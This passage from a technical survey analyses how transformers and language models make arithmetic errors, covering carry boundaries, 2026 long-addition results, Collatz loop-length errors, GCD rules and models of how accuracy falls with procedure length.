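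However, about 98.5% of random 20-digit sums meet that description, so nearly all the model's failures would meet it even if they had nothing to do with carries. Jelassi and colleagues provide better evidence by also plotting accuracy separately for each number of carries and each length of run. In 10,000 random sums, the usual size of their test sets, about 145 have no two consecutive carries. At the overall failure rate, the model would have got about 60 of those wrong, so a near-perfect score on them is evidence that carries matter. But only about seven sums in 10,000 have fewer than three carries, which is too few to establish a threshold at three.

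Consecutive carries are also a cruder measure than close carries. In 555 + 555, every column carries, but each reaches 10 without an incoming carry. In 48365 + 21637, the middle columns carry only because the units column did. Sorting by the number of carries groups both kinds together.

The carry boundary may not be the right way to sort errors in other operations. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) applied the formula from Wen and colleagues to products of two-digit numbers computed by Qwen3.5-2B, and it fitted worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74). Products without carries were still easier. But carries in multiplication can be much larger than in addition, with a carry potential of up to 17 for 99 × 99, and the digits of the answer depend on several partial products.

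Sorting the same model's errors by whether the digit was odd or even worked better. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong across all the products, which had factors of up to four digits. In 92.7% of those cases, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one, against about 44% expected by chance. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one instead. Small Llama and Gemma models showed no preference for the correct parity in the tens column, so the pattern may not carry over between models even for a single operation.

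### Sums of up to 1,000 digits in 2026

The best current models add much longer numbers than the ones Bie and colleagues tested. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026, giving each one 20 sums at each of five lengths. For six of them, the table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 and, in brackets, the number of replies that used up the token budget.

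| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 (1) | 9 (8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 (17) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 (2) | 0 (15) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 (9) | 0 (18) | 0 (20) |

All six solved every sum of 10 and 30 digits. With so few problems, small failure rates could go unnoticed. A model that fails on 5% of sums would have about a one in three chance of solving 20 in a row.

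The results are not directly comparable with those from 2025. Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, but Mohsenvand set the models' reasoning effort to high and allowed 32,768 tokens per reply, enough to write out a long calculation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing out steps rather than from better addition in a single pass. The token limit also affects the lowest scores in the table, where many failures are unfinished replies that provide no evidence about carries or alignment.

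GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every reply well within the budget, so their seven failures were all wrong answers. The sums of 300 and 1,000 digits contained about 4,900 close carries. Even if all three of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures began at a close carry, it would have missed only about one in 1,600.

Mohsenvand did not sort the errors by type, but the seven wrong answers each had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single lost carry could explain one wrong digit, but hundreds look more like the result of a skipped digit or a misaligned stretch. Gemma 4 31B's errors would be more useful to sort, since 15 of its answers to sums of 100 and 300 digits were complete but wrong.

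## When wrong answers follow a rule

Bie and colleagues recognised misaligned sums by reproducing the mistake and comparing the result with the model's answer. A tester can look for other faulty procedures in the same way. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) studied small transformers trained on a calculation with two loops and traced most of the models' wrong answers to one faulty procedure.

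### A calculation with two loops

The Collatz rule replaces a positive whole number n with n/2 if n is even and with (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule k times until the result is even, and then halves k′ times until the result is odd again.

Charton's slides for the talk *Mathematical Discovery* use 11 as an example. Applying the odd rule twice gives 17 and then 26, so k is 2. Halving 26 once gives 13, so k′ is 1 and the answer is 13.

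Each use of the odd rule multiplies n + 1 by 3/2. The whole calculation therefore has a formula:

answer = ((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

The hard part is finding k and k′, which depend on how n ends in binary. The number of 1s at the right-hand end is k, so k is 2 for 11, which is 1011 in binary. The last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both k and k′. For example, a number ending in 001 has the form 8p + 1, so the odd rule gives 12p + 2 and halving gives 6p + 1, which is odd, so k and k′ are both 1.

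Half of all odd numbers have a k of 1, a quarter have a k of 2, and so on. The same proportions hold for k′, whatever the value of k. A quarter of inputs therefore have the pair (1, 1), and an eighth have (2, 1).

### Classes of input learned together

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57, and encoded each digit as one token. Each model saw about 300 million random odd numbers below a trillion, with their answers. It had four layers for reading the input and one for writing the answer, which it wrote directly.

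On 100,000 new inputs, accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. Bases 8, 12, 16, 36 and 48 also reached at least 99.5%. Most other even bases scored between 91% and 99.5%, and the least accurate of them, base 38, scored about 82%. The best odd base, 33, reached 88 to 89%, but most odd bases stayed below 72%.

Even bases have an advantage because a number's last digits determine its last binary digits. In base 32, the last digit gives the last five binary digits. In an odd base, a model needs every digit to tell whether the number is odd.

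Many accuracies clustered at the same few levels because the models learned whole classes of input at once. The table shows the four lowest levels. Each row adds to the pairs learned in the rows above.

| Accuracy | Bases | Pairs (k, k′) added | Binary endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | (1, 1) | 001 |
| 37% | 11 | (2, 1) | 1011 |
| 55–56% | 5, 13, 19, 29, 35, 37, 53, 55 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 1101, 00111 |
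| 70–71% | 7, 21, 23, 25, 27, 31, 39, 41, 47, 49, 51 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 00101, 10011, 101111 |

The base-11 model correctly answered at least 96.6% of the inputs in its two classes and less than 1% of all others. Models in every base learned the classes in the same order, with smaller values of k + k′ first.

The errors are therefore far from independent. The models for bases 15 and 17 each got about 18% of inputs wrong, and they failed together on 16,955 of the 100,000 inputs. If their errors had been independent, they would have failed together on only about 3,200. Yet a tester who looked only at individual base-15 digits would probably have called these errors random, because the property that predicts them is hard to see in that base.

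The models may learn inputs with a larger k + k′ later because these inputs are rarer, or because recognising them takes more binary digits. Charton and Narayanan tried training with all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common. Most even-base models did worse, though a few improved slightly, and odd-base models got almost everything wrong. Rarity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. But the change stopped the odd-base models from learning even the easy classes, so the experiment can't show how much rarity contributes.

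### The right calculation with the wrong loop length

In base 27, 88% of the wrong answers were even, although the correct answer is always odd. Random guesses would have been even only half the time. Charton and Narayanan found that about three quarters of the model's wrong answers were exactly the correct answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. In these cases, the model had reached the right peak and then halved too few times.

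Two rules describe nearly all the errors in odd bases. If the model has learned inputs with the required k but only with smaller values of k′, it uses the largest of those values. If the required k is larger than any the model has learned, it uses the largest k it has learned and halves once.

The next table applies these rules to the base-19 model, which has learned the pairs (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 1). The inputs are small to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The last column contains predictions from the rules, not recorded outputs.

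| Full calculation | Correct lengths (k, k′) | Lengths used | Answer under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 13, correct |
| 19 → 29 → 44 → 22 → 11 | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 22, twice the correct answer |
| 53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5 | (1, 4) | (1, 2) | 20, four times the correct answer |
| 47 → 71 → 107 → 161 → 242 → 121 | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | About 80.5, two thirds of the correct answer |

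In the last row, the model switches from the odd rule to halving at 161, which is still odd, so the result isn't a whole number. The model has to output a whole number close to it.

If the rules hold across the full set of test inputs, the base-19 model should get 56.3% of them right and be wrong by an exact power of two on another 31.3%, since 87.5% of odd numbers have a k of 3 or less. Both figures are very close to the measured shares, as are the results of the same calculation for three other bases.

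| Base | Correct, expected | Correct, measured | Power-of-two errors, expected | Power-of-two errors, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| 11 | 37.5% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| 19 | 56.3% | 55.9% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| 27 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 21.6% |

Charton and Narayanan give the share of errors explained as about 90%, over 90%, and 97% on average in different places. For base 19, the share is about 97%, because power-of-two errors make up 70% of that model's mistakes and the rule for large k covers 90% of the rest.

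In even bases the pattern is less exact. The last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the models had learned that answers are always odd. When the wrong loop length led to an even number, they usually wrote a nearby odd number. In base 26 the difference was typically 1, 13 or 169. Sometimes the models left off the last digit instead. Counting both variants, answers close to a power-of-two multiple made up about 80% of errors in the three even bases that Charton and Narayanan examined most closely.

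### Errors of control and errors of calculation

When the model makes a power-of-two error in base 27, its arithmetic is correct. The number it produces, which can have up to a dozen or so decimal digits, would be exactly right if the halving stopped there. This is an error of control, in which the model repeats an operation the wrong number of times, rather than an error of calculation, in which an operation gives the wrong result. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the long Collatz step is hard because of its loops, not its arithmetic.

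Charton and Narayanan also trained models to output only the loop lengths, k and k′, which removes the arithmetic. Odd-base models never got past 25% accuracy because they always answered 1 and 1. This fits the conclusion, but many of the same bases had done much better on the full task, which requires both the loop lengths and the arithmetic. Charton and Narayanan suggest that training got stuck, since answering 1 and 1 gets at least one of the two numbers right for 75% of inputs. The low score may therefore reflect a training problem more than the difficulty of finding the lengths.

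The most accurate models made a different kind of error. The base-24 model gave 243 wrong answers, 204 of them within 1% of the correct one. A miscounted loop would normally have changed the answer by much more. In one case the model wrote a ten-digit number in base 24 with only the sixth and seventh digits wrong. These errors occurred mostly at large values of k, but they look like arithmetic errors. Once a model has learned nearly all the loop lengths, arithmetic may become what limits its accuracy.

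The outputs also don't show that the network runs a loop. With k fixed at 3, the formula multiplies n + 1 by 27/8, which a network could learn as a single operation. It might learn a separate formula for each class of input and sometimes apply the wrong one. "Wrong loop length" describes the answer accurately whether the network runs a loop or selects a formula, but Charton and Narayanan did not examine the activations to find out which the models do.

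*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado, 2026) looked inside similar networks on a simpler task. The model applied a Collatz rule once, giving n/2 for even numbers and 3n + 1 for odd ones, so it only had to decide which case applied. In base 8, after 2,000 training updates, a probe could tell odd inputs from even ones with 99.7% accuracy, while only 38% of the model's answers were right. Removing the direction the probe found in the activations lowered the model's accuracy by up to 8.2 percentage points later in training, so the model was using at least some of this information.

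Calculation was harder than control in this task. A base-8 model eventually got 99.7% of even inputs right but only 94.9% of odd ones, which need carries. When Gomezjurado left odd numbers with long carry chains out of the training data, accuracy on odd inputs levelled off at 38.3%. The result probably differs from that for the long Collatz step because in base 8 the last digit is enough to choose the right case. Whether control or calculation causes more errors depends on the task and how its input is represented.

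### Three rules for greatest common divisors

Wrong answers can also reveal which test a model has failed to learn. For *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. Three rules described their answers:

1. All pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer, with very few exceptions.
2. The correct answers are products of primes that divide the number base.
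3. For any other divisor, the model gives the largest of its correct answers that divides it.

The greatest common divisor of 45 and 60 is 15. In base 10, the rules give 5, because the last digits show that both numbers are divisible by 5 but not whether they are divisible by 3. In base 2, the rules give 1. The error is predictable even though it involves no loop or faulty arithmetic. The model groups inputs by the divisors it can recognise, which don't include 3.

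A model can score well without having learned much. The base-10 model solved 84.7% of random greatest common divisor problems but could produce only 13 of the divisors from 1 to 100. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1, so a model that always answered 1 would get most problems right.

The rules also depend on the training data. When Charton made all divisors from 1 to 100 equally common, the base-10 model still treated pairs with a divisor of 1, 3, 7 or 9 alike, but its answer for the group kept changing. Over five successive rounds of training, its most common answer was 1, 19, 73, 7 and then 13. After one of these rounds, accuracy fell from 81% to 6%, though the model still grouped the inputs the same way. A base-1000 model trained this way stopped giving consistent answers within a group, yet later learned 95 of the 100 divisors, so predictable errors don't reliably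 indicate a better model.

Repeated test problems can make errors look more regular than they are. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a model to raise one number to the power of another and give the remainder after dividing by a third. Partway through training, the model answered 19 on all 10,012 test problems whose correct answer was 91, but only 512 of those problems were distinct. On a larger set without duplicates, the most common wrong answer was 1, and 19 appeared mainly for common inputs.

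### How far the findings reach

These networks learned one task from scratch, with exact answers and a known distribution of inputs, but even then errors don't always fall into neat classes. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers learned to add four numbers, and their errors were scattered around the correct sum and shrank during training. Results can also change with the setup. Gomezjurado's base-2 model ended with no correct answers, while Charton and Narayanan's base-2 model got more than 95% right on the longer calculation.

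Large language models learn from mixed text and may combine several heuristics on one problem, so a single rule is less likely to cover 90% of their errors. The distinction between control and calculation still applies to them. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, could predict the output of 427 short programs. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time. The study sorted their errors into nine categories, including separate ones for computation and for control flow, which determines which lines run and how often. Giving the models a tool corrected 58% of the computation errors. A calculator would not help a model that performs each operation correctly but stops the loop too early.

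To look for such errors in another task, a tester can rerun each failed problem with one repetition too many or too few and compare the results with the model's answers. Exact matches on long numbers are strong evidence, since they would rarely happen by chance. Approximate matches are weaker evidence, especially if the tester tries many faulty procedures, so the tester should check any rule on new errors that weren't used to find it.

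## How accuracy falls as the procedure gets longer

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, because every step has to be right. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in a debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates one token at a time, and he argued that even a small chance of error at each token makes a long correct answer very unlikely.

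Sinha and colleagues use the formula to find the horizon H, the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s gives H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When step accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. For the horizon at a 50% success rate to keep doubling, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and so on, by smaller and smaller amounts. Sinha and colleagues therefore draw a more hopeful conclusion than LeCun from the same formula. They conclude that progress that looks slow on short tests can still produce rapid growth in the length of task a model completes.

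The formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, and it does not specify what counts as a step. LeCun counted tokens, but someone testing long addition could count columns, or only the close carries. A 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries. If the model gets 99% of columns right, it should solve 47% of such sums. If it errs only at close carries and gets 99% of those right, it should solve 86%.

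### The effect of accidental recovery

Dziri and colleagues prove two versions of the compounding argument. One covers steps that don't depend on each other, followed by an operation that combines their results. In long multiplication, each such step multiplies the first number by one digit of the second, and the combining operation shifts and adds the products. The proof assumes that the model combines results perfectly, gets each separate step wrong with probability ε, and makes these errors independently. Wrong partial results may still combine into the right answer by luck, with a probability below some bound b. The chance of a correct answer after n steps is then less than

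b + (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − b)

For multiplication, b itself shrinks exponentially as n grows, so accuracy falls to zero.

The other proposition covers a chain in which each step takes the previous result. Here b is the highest probability that a step with a wrong input produces the right output. If sₙ is the probability that the result is right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + b(1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term counts runs that were right and stayed right, and the second counts runs that were wrong and recovered. As n grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches b / (b + ε). (The main text of *Faith and Fate* contains slips in its statement of both results. The versions here follow the proofs in its appendix.)

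Recovery makes a large difference to accuracy in long runs. With an error rate of 1% per step and no recovery, 37% of 100-step runs end with the right value, and the share keeps falling towards zero as runs get longer. If b, the chance at each step that a wrong value becomes right again, is also 1%, the share levels off at 50%. If b is 10%, it levels off at 91%.

The size of b depends on which values have to be right. In column addition, a wrong carry makes the next carry wrong only if the column's digits sum to 9, which happens in 10% of random columns. A model that miscomputed 1% of its carries would therefore have the right carry about 99% of the time, even after thousands of columns. But each wrong carry leaves a wrong digit in the answer that later steps can't correct. When Dziri and colleagues apply their result to multiplication by a one-digit number, they count the digits already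 written as part of the state, so recovery is very unlikely and accuracy falls to zero.

The second result also extends to tasks with several valid solutions, where b becomes the chance of returning from an invalid state to a valid one. It is reasonable to assume that b is low if the model recovers only by luck. A model that rereads its work and fixes mistakes could have a much higher b, but we would have to measure it to know how high.

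The independence assumption matters too. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same partial product and gets a random 1% of these products wrong. Each first number has only ten possible partial products, one for each digit from 0 to 9 that can appear in the second number. About 90% of first numbers would have no faulty product, and the model could correctly multiply those by a number of any length. Its accuracy would level off near 90% instead of falling to zero. The surrounding text also affects a real model's answers, so its behaviour probably lies between this case and fully independent errors.

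Neither proof uses any property of transformers, so the results apply to any accurate but imperfect method of carrying out such steps, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledge.

### Where the first close-carry error falls

If slips are independent, we can predict both how accuracy falls with length and where the first error should fall. Bie and colleagues tested the second prediction on addition. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first close-carry error.

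If the model errs at each close carry with probability ε, the chance of exactly i successes before the first error is ε(1 − ε)ⁱ, which is a geometric distribution. First errors become rarer towards the end of the sum even though the risk stays constant, because fewer runs are still correct. With an error rate of 5%, for example, 5% of runs would fail at the first close carry and 2.4% at the fifteenth. Bie and colleagues chose the rate for each model to match its overall failures, so their test checks only the shape of the distribution.

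The observed distributions were often close to the predicted ones, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models erred less often than predicted at the last close carry, so the risk, if anything, fell at the end of the run. This carry is the one nearest the units column, and Bie and colleagues note that accuracy was generally higher for the lowest digits.

This is good evidence that the error rate doesn't rise steadily within these sums, but only for close-carry errors. The test included correct answers and close-carry errors but left out misaligned numbers, which caused most of the failures of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

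A geometric distribution of first errors also doesn't rule out the operand account. Suppose a model erred mainly when the lower digits came very close to the carry boundary, as Qwen3-4B did in tests by Wen and colleagues. In random sums, these difficult columns would fall at random positions, so the first errors would look much like independent ones.

### Noise that builds up in attention

Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation in which errors at different steps are related. In the tasks they study, each step needs only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. They suggest that the model's attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting disturbance grows with the length of the context until it changes the output.

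The derivation compares the real model with an imaginary one that performs the task perfectly. It makes four assumptions:

1. On a given task, the language model behaves like a smaller transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of the perfect one.
2. The model writes a wrong token when its final vector is further than a threshold τ from the perfect model's vector.
3. The largest such deviation during a run has q components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
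4. The variance grows with the length c of the task, according to v = σ²c^(2α).

An answer is correct only if no token's deviation crosses the threshold, so the outcome depends on the largest deviation. This reasoning doesn't require errors at different tokens to be independent, and they may not be, since a slight error in how the model represents an early digit can disturb every later step that gives weight to that digit.

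The exponent α describes how disturbances add up. If they are unrelated, many cancel out and the variance grows in proportion to length, so α is 1/2. If they all push in the same direction, the deviation grows in proportion to length and the variance grows with the square of length, so α is 1. Raju and Netrapalli argue that the second case is plausible when the context repeats the same few digits, because each 7, for example, can contribute the same error if the model doesn't properly use the digit's position.

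The sum of the q squared components, divided by v, follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The run succeeds if that sum is below τ²/v. Defining r as qσ²/τ² gives

accuracy = P(χ²(q) < q / (r c^(2α)))

The parameter r measures noise relative to the threshold, and q is meant to represent the number of directions in which a plausible error can push the output. Raju and Netrapalli write the same expression with gamma functions. For q = 2 and α = 1, it simplifies to

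accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

One column of the next table shows this simple case with r = 0.0001. The other two show hypothetical models with the same accuracy at length 100. One makes independent errors, and the other has an error rate that rises in proportion to the step number.

| Length | Attention noise | Independent slips | Rising error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
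| 200 | 22% | 40% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |

Under the noise formula, accuracy stays nearly level and then drops steeply as tasks get longer. Short tasks almost always succeed because choosing a token discards any deviation below the threshold. Independent slips cannot produce this shape because they make accuracy fall fastest at the start.

For very long tasks, the noise formula predicts a slower decline than either alternative. The chance that a chi-squared variable falls below a small value x is proportional to x^(q/2). Here x is q / (r c^(2α)), so accuracy falls as c^(−αq). In the simple case this is c^(−2), so doubling the length of a very long task divides accuracy by four. (Raju and Netrapalli print c^(−2αq) in their main text, but the formula in their appendix also gives c^(−αq).) The difference between the noise formula's prediction and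 the alternatives is hard to test because nearly every run fails at such lengths.

### Eight tasks and three models

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. The tests yielded about 200,000 usable prompts, typically 200 for each model and length. They counted only completely correct final answers as successes.

They fixed α at 1 and fitted r and q separately for each model and task. The table gives the approximate length at which each fitted curve falls to 50% accuracy, calculated from their parameters.

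| Task | Unit of length | Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | Elements | 66 | 72 | 173 |
| Repeated multiplication and addition | Steps | 104 | 51 | 196 |
| Largest sum without neighbours | Elements | 90 | 55 | 85 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moves | 69 | 37 | 130 |
| Plain addition | Digits | 20 | 19 | Formula failed |
| Addition by a prescribed method | Digits | 27 | 36 | 46 |
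| Binary addition | Digits | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Multiplying 7,869 by a longer number | Digits | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The formula fit well in most cases, although it overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists. It failed completely on plain addition with Pro, whose accuracy was erratic until the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli blame this failure on their first assumption, since no single small transformer could describe a model that switches methods from one length to another.

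The results for the repeated calculation contradict the claim that transformers can't combine steps. In this task, the model multiplies a running value by one number and adds another, with all values kept between −9 and 9. Each step needs the previous result, yet Pro's fitted accuracy stays above 50% for nearly 200 steps, probably helped by written reasoning.

### What a good fit leaves undecided

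A formula can fit the data even if the mechanism proposed to explain it is wrong. Raju and Netrapalli compared several values of α. Averaged over all tasks and models, the misfit score (lower is better) was 0.49 for both α = 1/2 and α = 1, and 0.48 for the best value, α = 0.74. The data therefore can't show whether the disturbances are unrelated or all point the same way, although that is central to the proposed mechanism.

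Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which they interpret as the number of plausible wrong outputs. In binary addition, however, there is only one wrong digit at each place, yet the fitted q is between 5 and 10. In plain decimal addition, which has nine wrong digits at each place, q is 1.5 for Flash and 2.3 for DeepSeek R1. Mistakes in a model's written reasoning might add more ways to go wrong, but then q is no longer a simple count of wrong answers.

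Binary addition may also be harder because long carry cascades are far more common in random binary operands than in decimal ones. A column passes on an incoming carry without creating one of its own if its digits sum to one less than the base, which happens in half of random binary columns and a tenth of decimal ones. The noise formula includes any such effect in r and q but doesn't identify it separately.

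The comparison with independent slips is also uneven, because the independent-slip formula has one parameter and the noise formula has two. A fairer test would include other two-parameter curves, such as one in which the error rate rises with the step number at an adjustable speed. Some of these curves would also have a plateau and a steep drop.

Bie and colleagues' results could be consistent with a formula in which slips are not independent, because their test covered only sums with the same number of close carries and similar lengths. If a model's error rate is constant within a sum but higher in longer sums, the distribution of its first errors will still look geometric at any one length. Repeating the test with 5, 15 and 30 close carries would show whether the rate changes.

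Adding irrelevant digits to the context without changing the calculation would test the attention explanation more directly. Accuracy should fall if noise from irrelevant tokens causes the errors, but there would be no reason for it to change if the errors are independent slips in the calculation. Raju and Netrapalli found that tagging digits with their place helped Flash multiply, which fits their explanation, but the tagged prompt also prescribed a different method.

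### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, used puzzles to argue that language models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain level of difficulty. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models solved small puzzles but failed at larger ones.

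Some critics objected that the largest puzzles need longer answers than a model can write. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move. Failure at that size is weak evidence about reasoning if the model can't write that much. But a 10-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, which would fit in about 10,000 tokens, so output limits are a less convincing explanation for failure there unless the model uses many of its tokens reasoning before it answers.

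Sinha and colleagues object for a different reason. They distinguish planning (deciding on the steps) from execution (carrying them out), and argue that the models planned correctly but failed in execution, since they began with many correct moves. These moves are weaker evidence of planning than Sinha and colleagues suggest, because a model could have memorised the opening of a familiar puzzle.

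Each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 60% with 9, 13% with 11 and 2% with 12.

To support their distinction, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the information needed to follow it. In the dictionary task described earlier, the models only had to look up numbers and add them. When Qwen3-32B received one word per turn and had to reply with the running total, it almost always got the first step right, but fewer than half its runs were still free of mistakes by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs got longer, partly because earlier mistakes in the context made new ones more likely.

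Models that reasoned before answering could handle much longer lists in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If mistakes were independent, those results would mean one mistake in about 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model can add a list in groups rather than in order, so these figures may not apply to a puzzle in which each move depends on the last.

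Raju and Netrapalli gave the model the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi and asked for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order, which made a memorised solution less useful. The position of the rightmost 1 in the binary move number determines which disk moves. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk also goes round the pegs in a fixed direction, so the model never has to search for a move.

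Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the noise formula fitted the decline. A model can therefore fail in this way even when it doesn't have to plan. This result doesn't establish why the models failed in the original experiment. Nor does the fit prove that attention noise caused the decline here, because the model also had to count the moves and track every disk's position, and a failure in either could end a run.

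*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shojaee and colleagues had themselves found that models could fail with the full solution procedure in the prompt. The two sides therefore agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether failing to follow a known procedure is a failure of reasoning. Checking what happens after the first wrong move is more useful for diagnosis. If a tester restores the correct position and the model continues without difficulty, the error was probably an isolated slip. If the model immediately goes wrong again, it has lost its place or stopped following the rule.

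### From 5 steps to 95

Panda and colleagues tested 15 models on a benchmark of 55,000 problems, each a written arithmetic procedure of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts with two numbers, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. The models ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to over a trillion and included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, but not the leading commercial systems.

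On average, the models' first answer was correct for 63% of 5-step procedures and 20% of 95-step ones. Accuracy would fall much faster if errors were independent and equally likely at every step. Solving 63% of 5-step procedures would then require about 91% accuracy per step, and a model with that accuracy would solve only about one 95-step procedure in 6,500.

Averaging over easier and harder problems can explain a decline of this kind. Suppose each step is correct 99% of the time in half the problems and 80% of the time in the other half, with independent errors. Average accuracy would be 64% at 5 steps and 19% at 95, almost the same as the measured figures. By 95 steps, all the remaining successes would come from the easier half. The real results combine very different models and operations, and accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 percentage points higher than on multiplication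 and division. Testers should therefore fit a separate curve for each model and operation.

Some of the lost accuracy had causes other than wrong arithmetic. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of replies with an answer in the required format fell by about 25 percentage points. Models also left out steps in their visible reasoning more often when procedures were longer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of replies with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points. Models hardly ever corrected a wrong answer within the same reply, so these corrections had little effect on average accuracy.

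Average accuracy also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could reach back seven results instead of using the most recent ones. This suggests that finding the right earlier value is part of the difficulty, as in the experiments by Mehrotra and colleagues in which the software withheld values.

Longer procedures can also involve larger numbers. If every step adds the two most recent results, the values grow like Fibonacci numbers, and two inputs between 1 and 10 produce a result of about 20 digits after 95 steps. Multiplication can produce far larger values, and the benchmark requires answers to match to three decimal places. Panda and colleagues found no consistent relation between the size of the answer and accuracy across models, but they did not hold the size of the intermediate numbers constant. Procedures that keep every result within a fixed range, as Raju and Netrapalli's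 repeated calculation does, would separate the effect of more steps from the effect of harder steps.

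## Whether one mistake makes the next more likely

A mistake can lead to further wrong values in two ways. The model may compute correctly from a value that is already wrong, which produces a propagated error. Or it may make new mistakes in the computation itself more often than it did before.

| Turn | Number | Correct total | Model's total | Correct from its previous total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
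| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | −5 | 7 | 9 | No |
| 3 | 30 | 37 | 39 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 45 | 46 | No |

Three of the four totals are wrong, but the model made only two mistakes. To find out whether the first mistake made the second more likely, a tester would need to know how often the model fails at turn 4 after getting turn 2 right.

### The chance of a first error

Let hₜ be the chance that a run has its first error at step t, given that it has had none before. To estimate it, a tester divides the number of runs whose first error falls at step t by the number that reach step t without an error. The share of runs that survive n steps is then

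S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

This formula doesn't require errors to be independent. If hₜ is the same at every step, it reduces to pⁿ from the previous section.

Self-conditioning cannot affect hₜ, because the context contains no mistakes before the first one. If hₜ rises during a run, something else must be the cause, such as a longer context or harder operands. If self-conditioning occurs, runs that already contain a mistake should produce new mistakes at a higher rate than hₜ at the same step with similar operands.

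The position of first errors is not a substitute for hₜ, because first errors become rarer later in a run even when the risk is constant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several language models work together. The fault that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, but that doesn't mean the early steps were riskier.

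Differences between runs can also distort hₜ. Suppose half of all runs have a 1% chance of error at each step and the other half have a 9% chance, with errors independent within each run. The table shows 10,000 such runs.

| Step | Runs with no error so far | Share of these from the 9% group | Chance of a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 4,964 | 17% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 3,105 | 2% | 1.1% |

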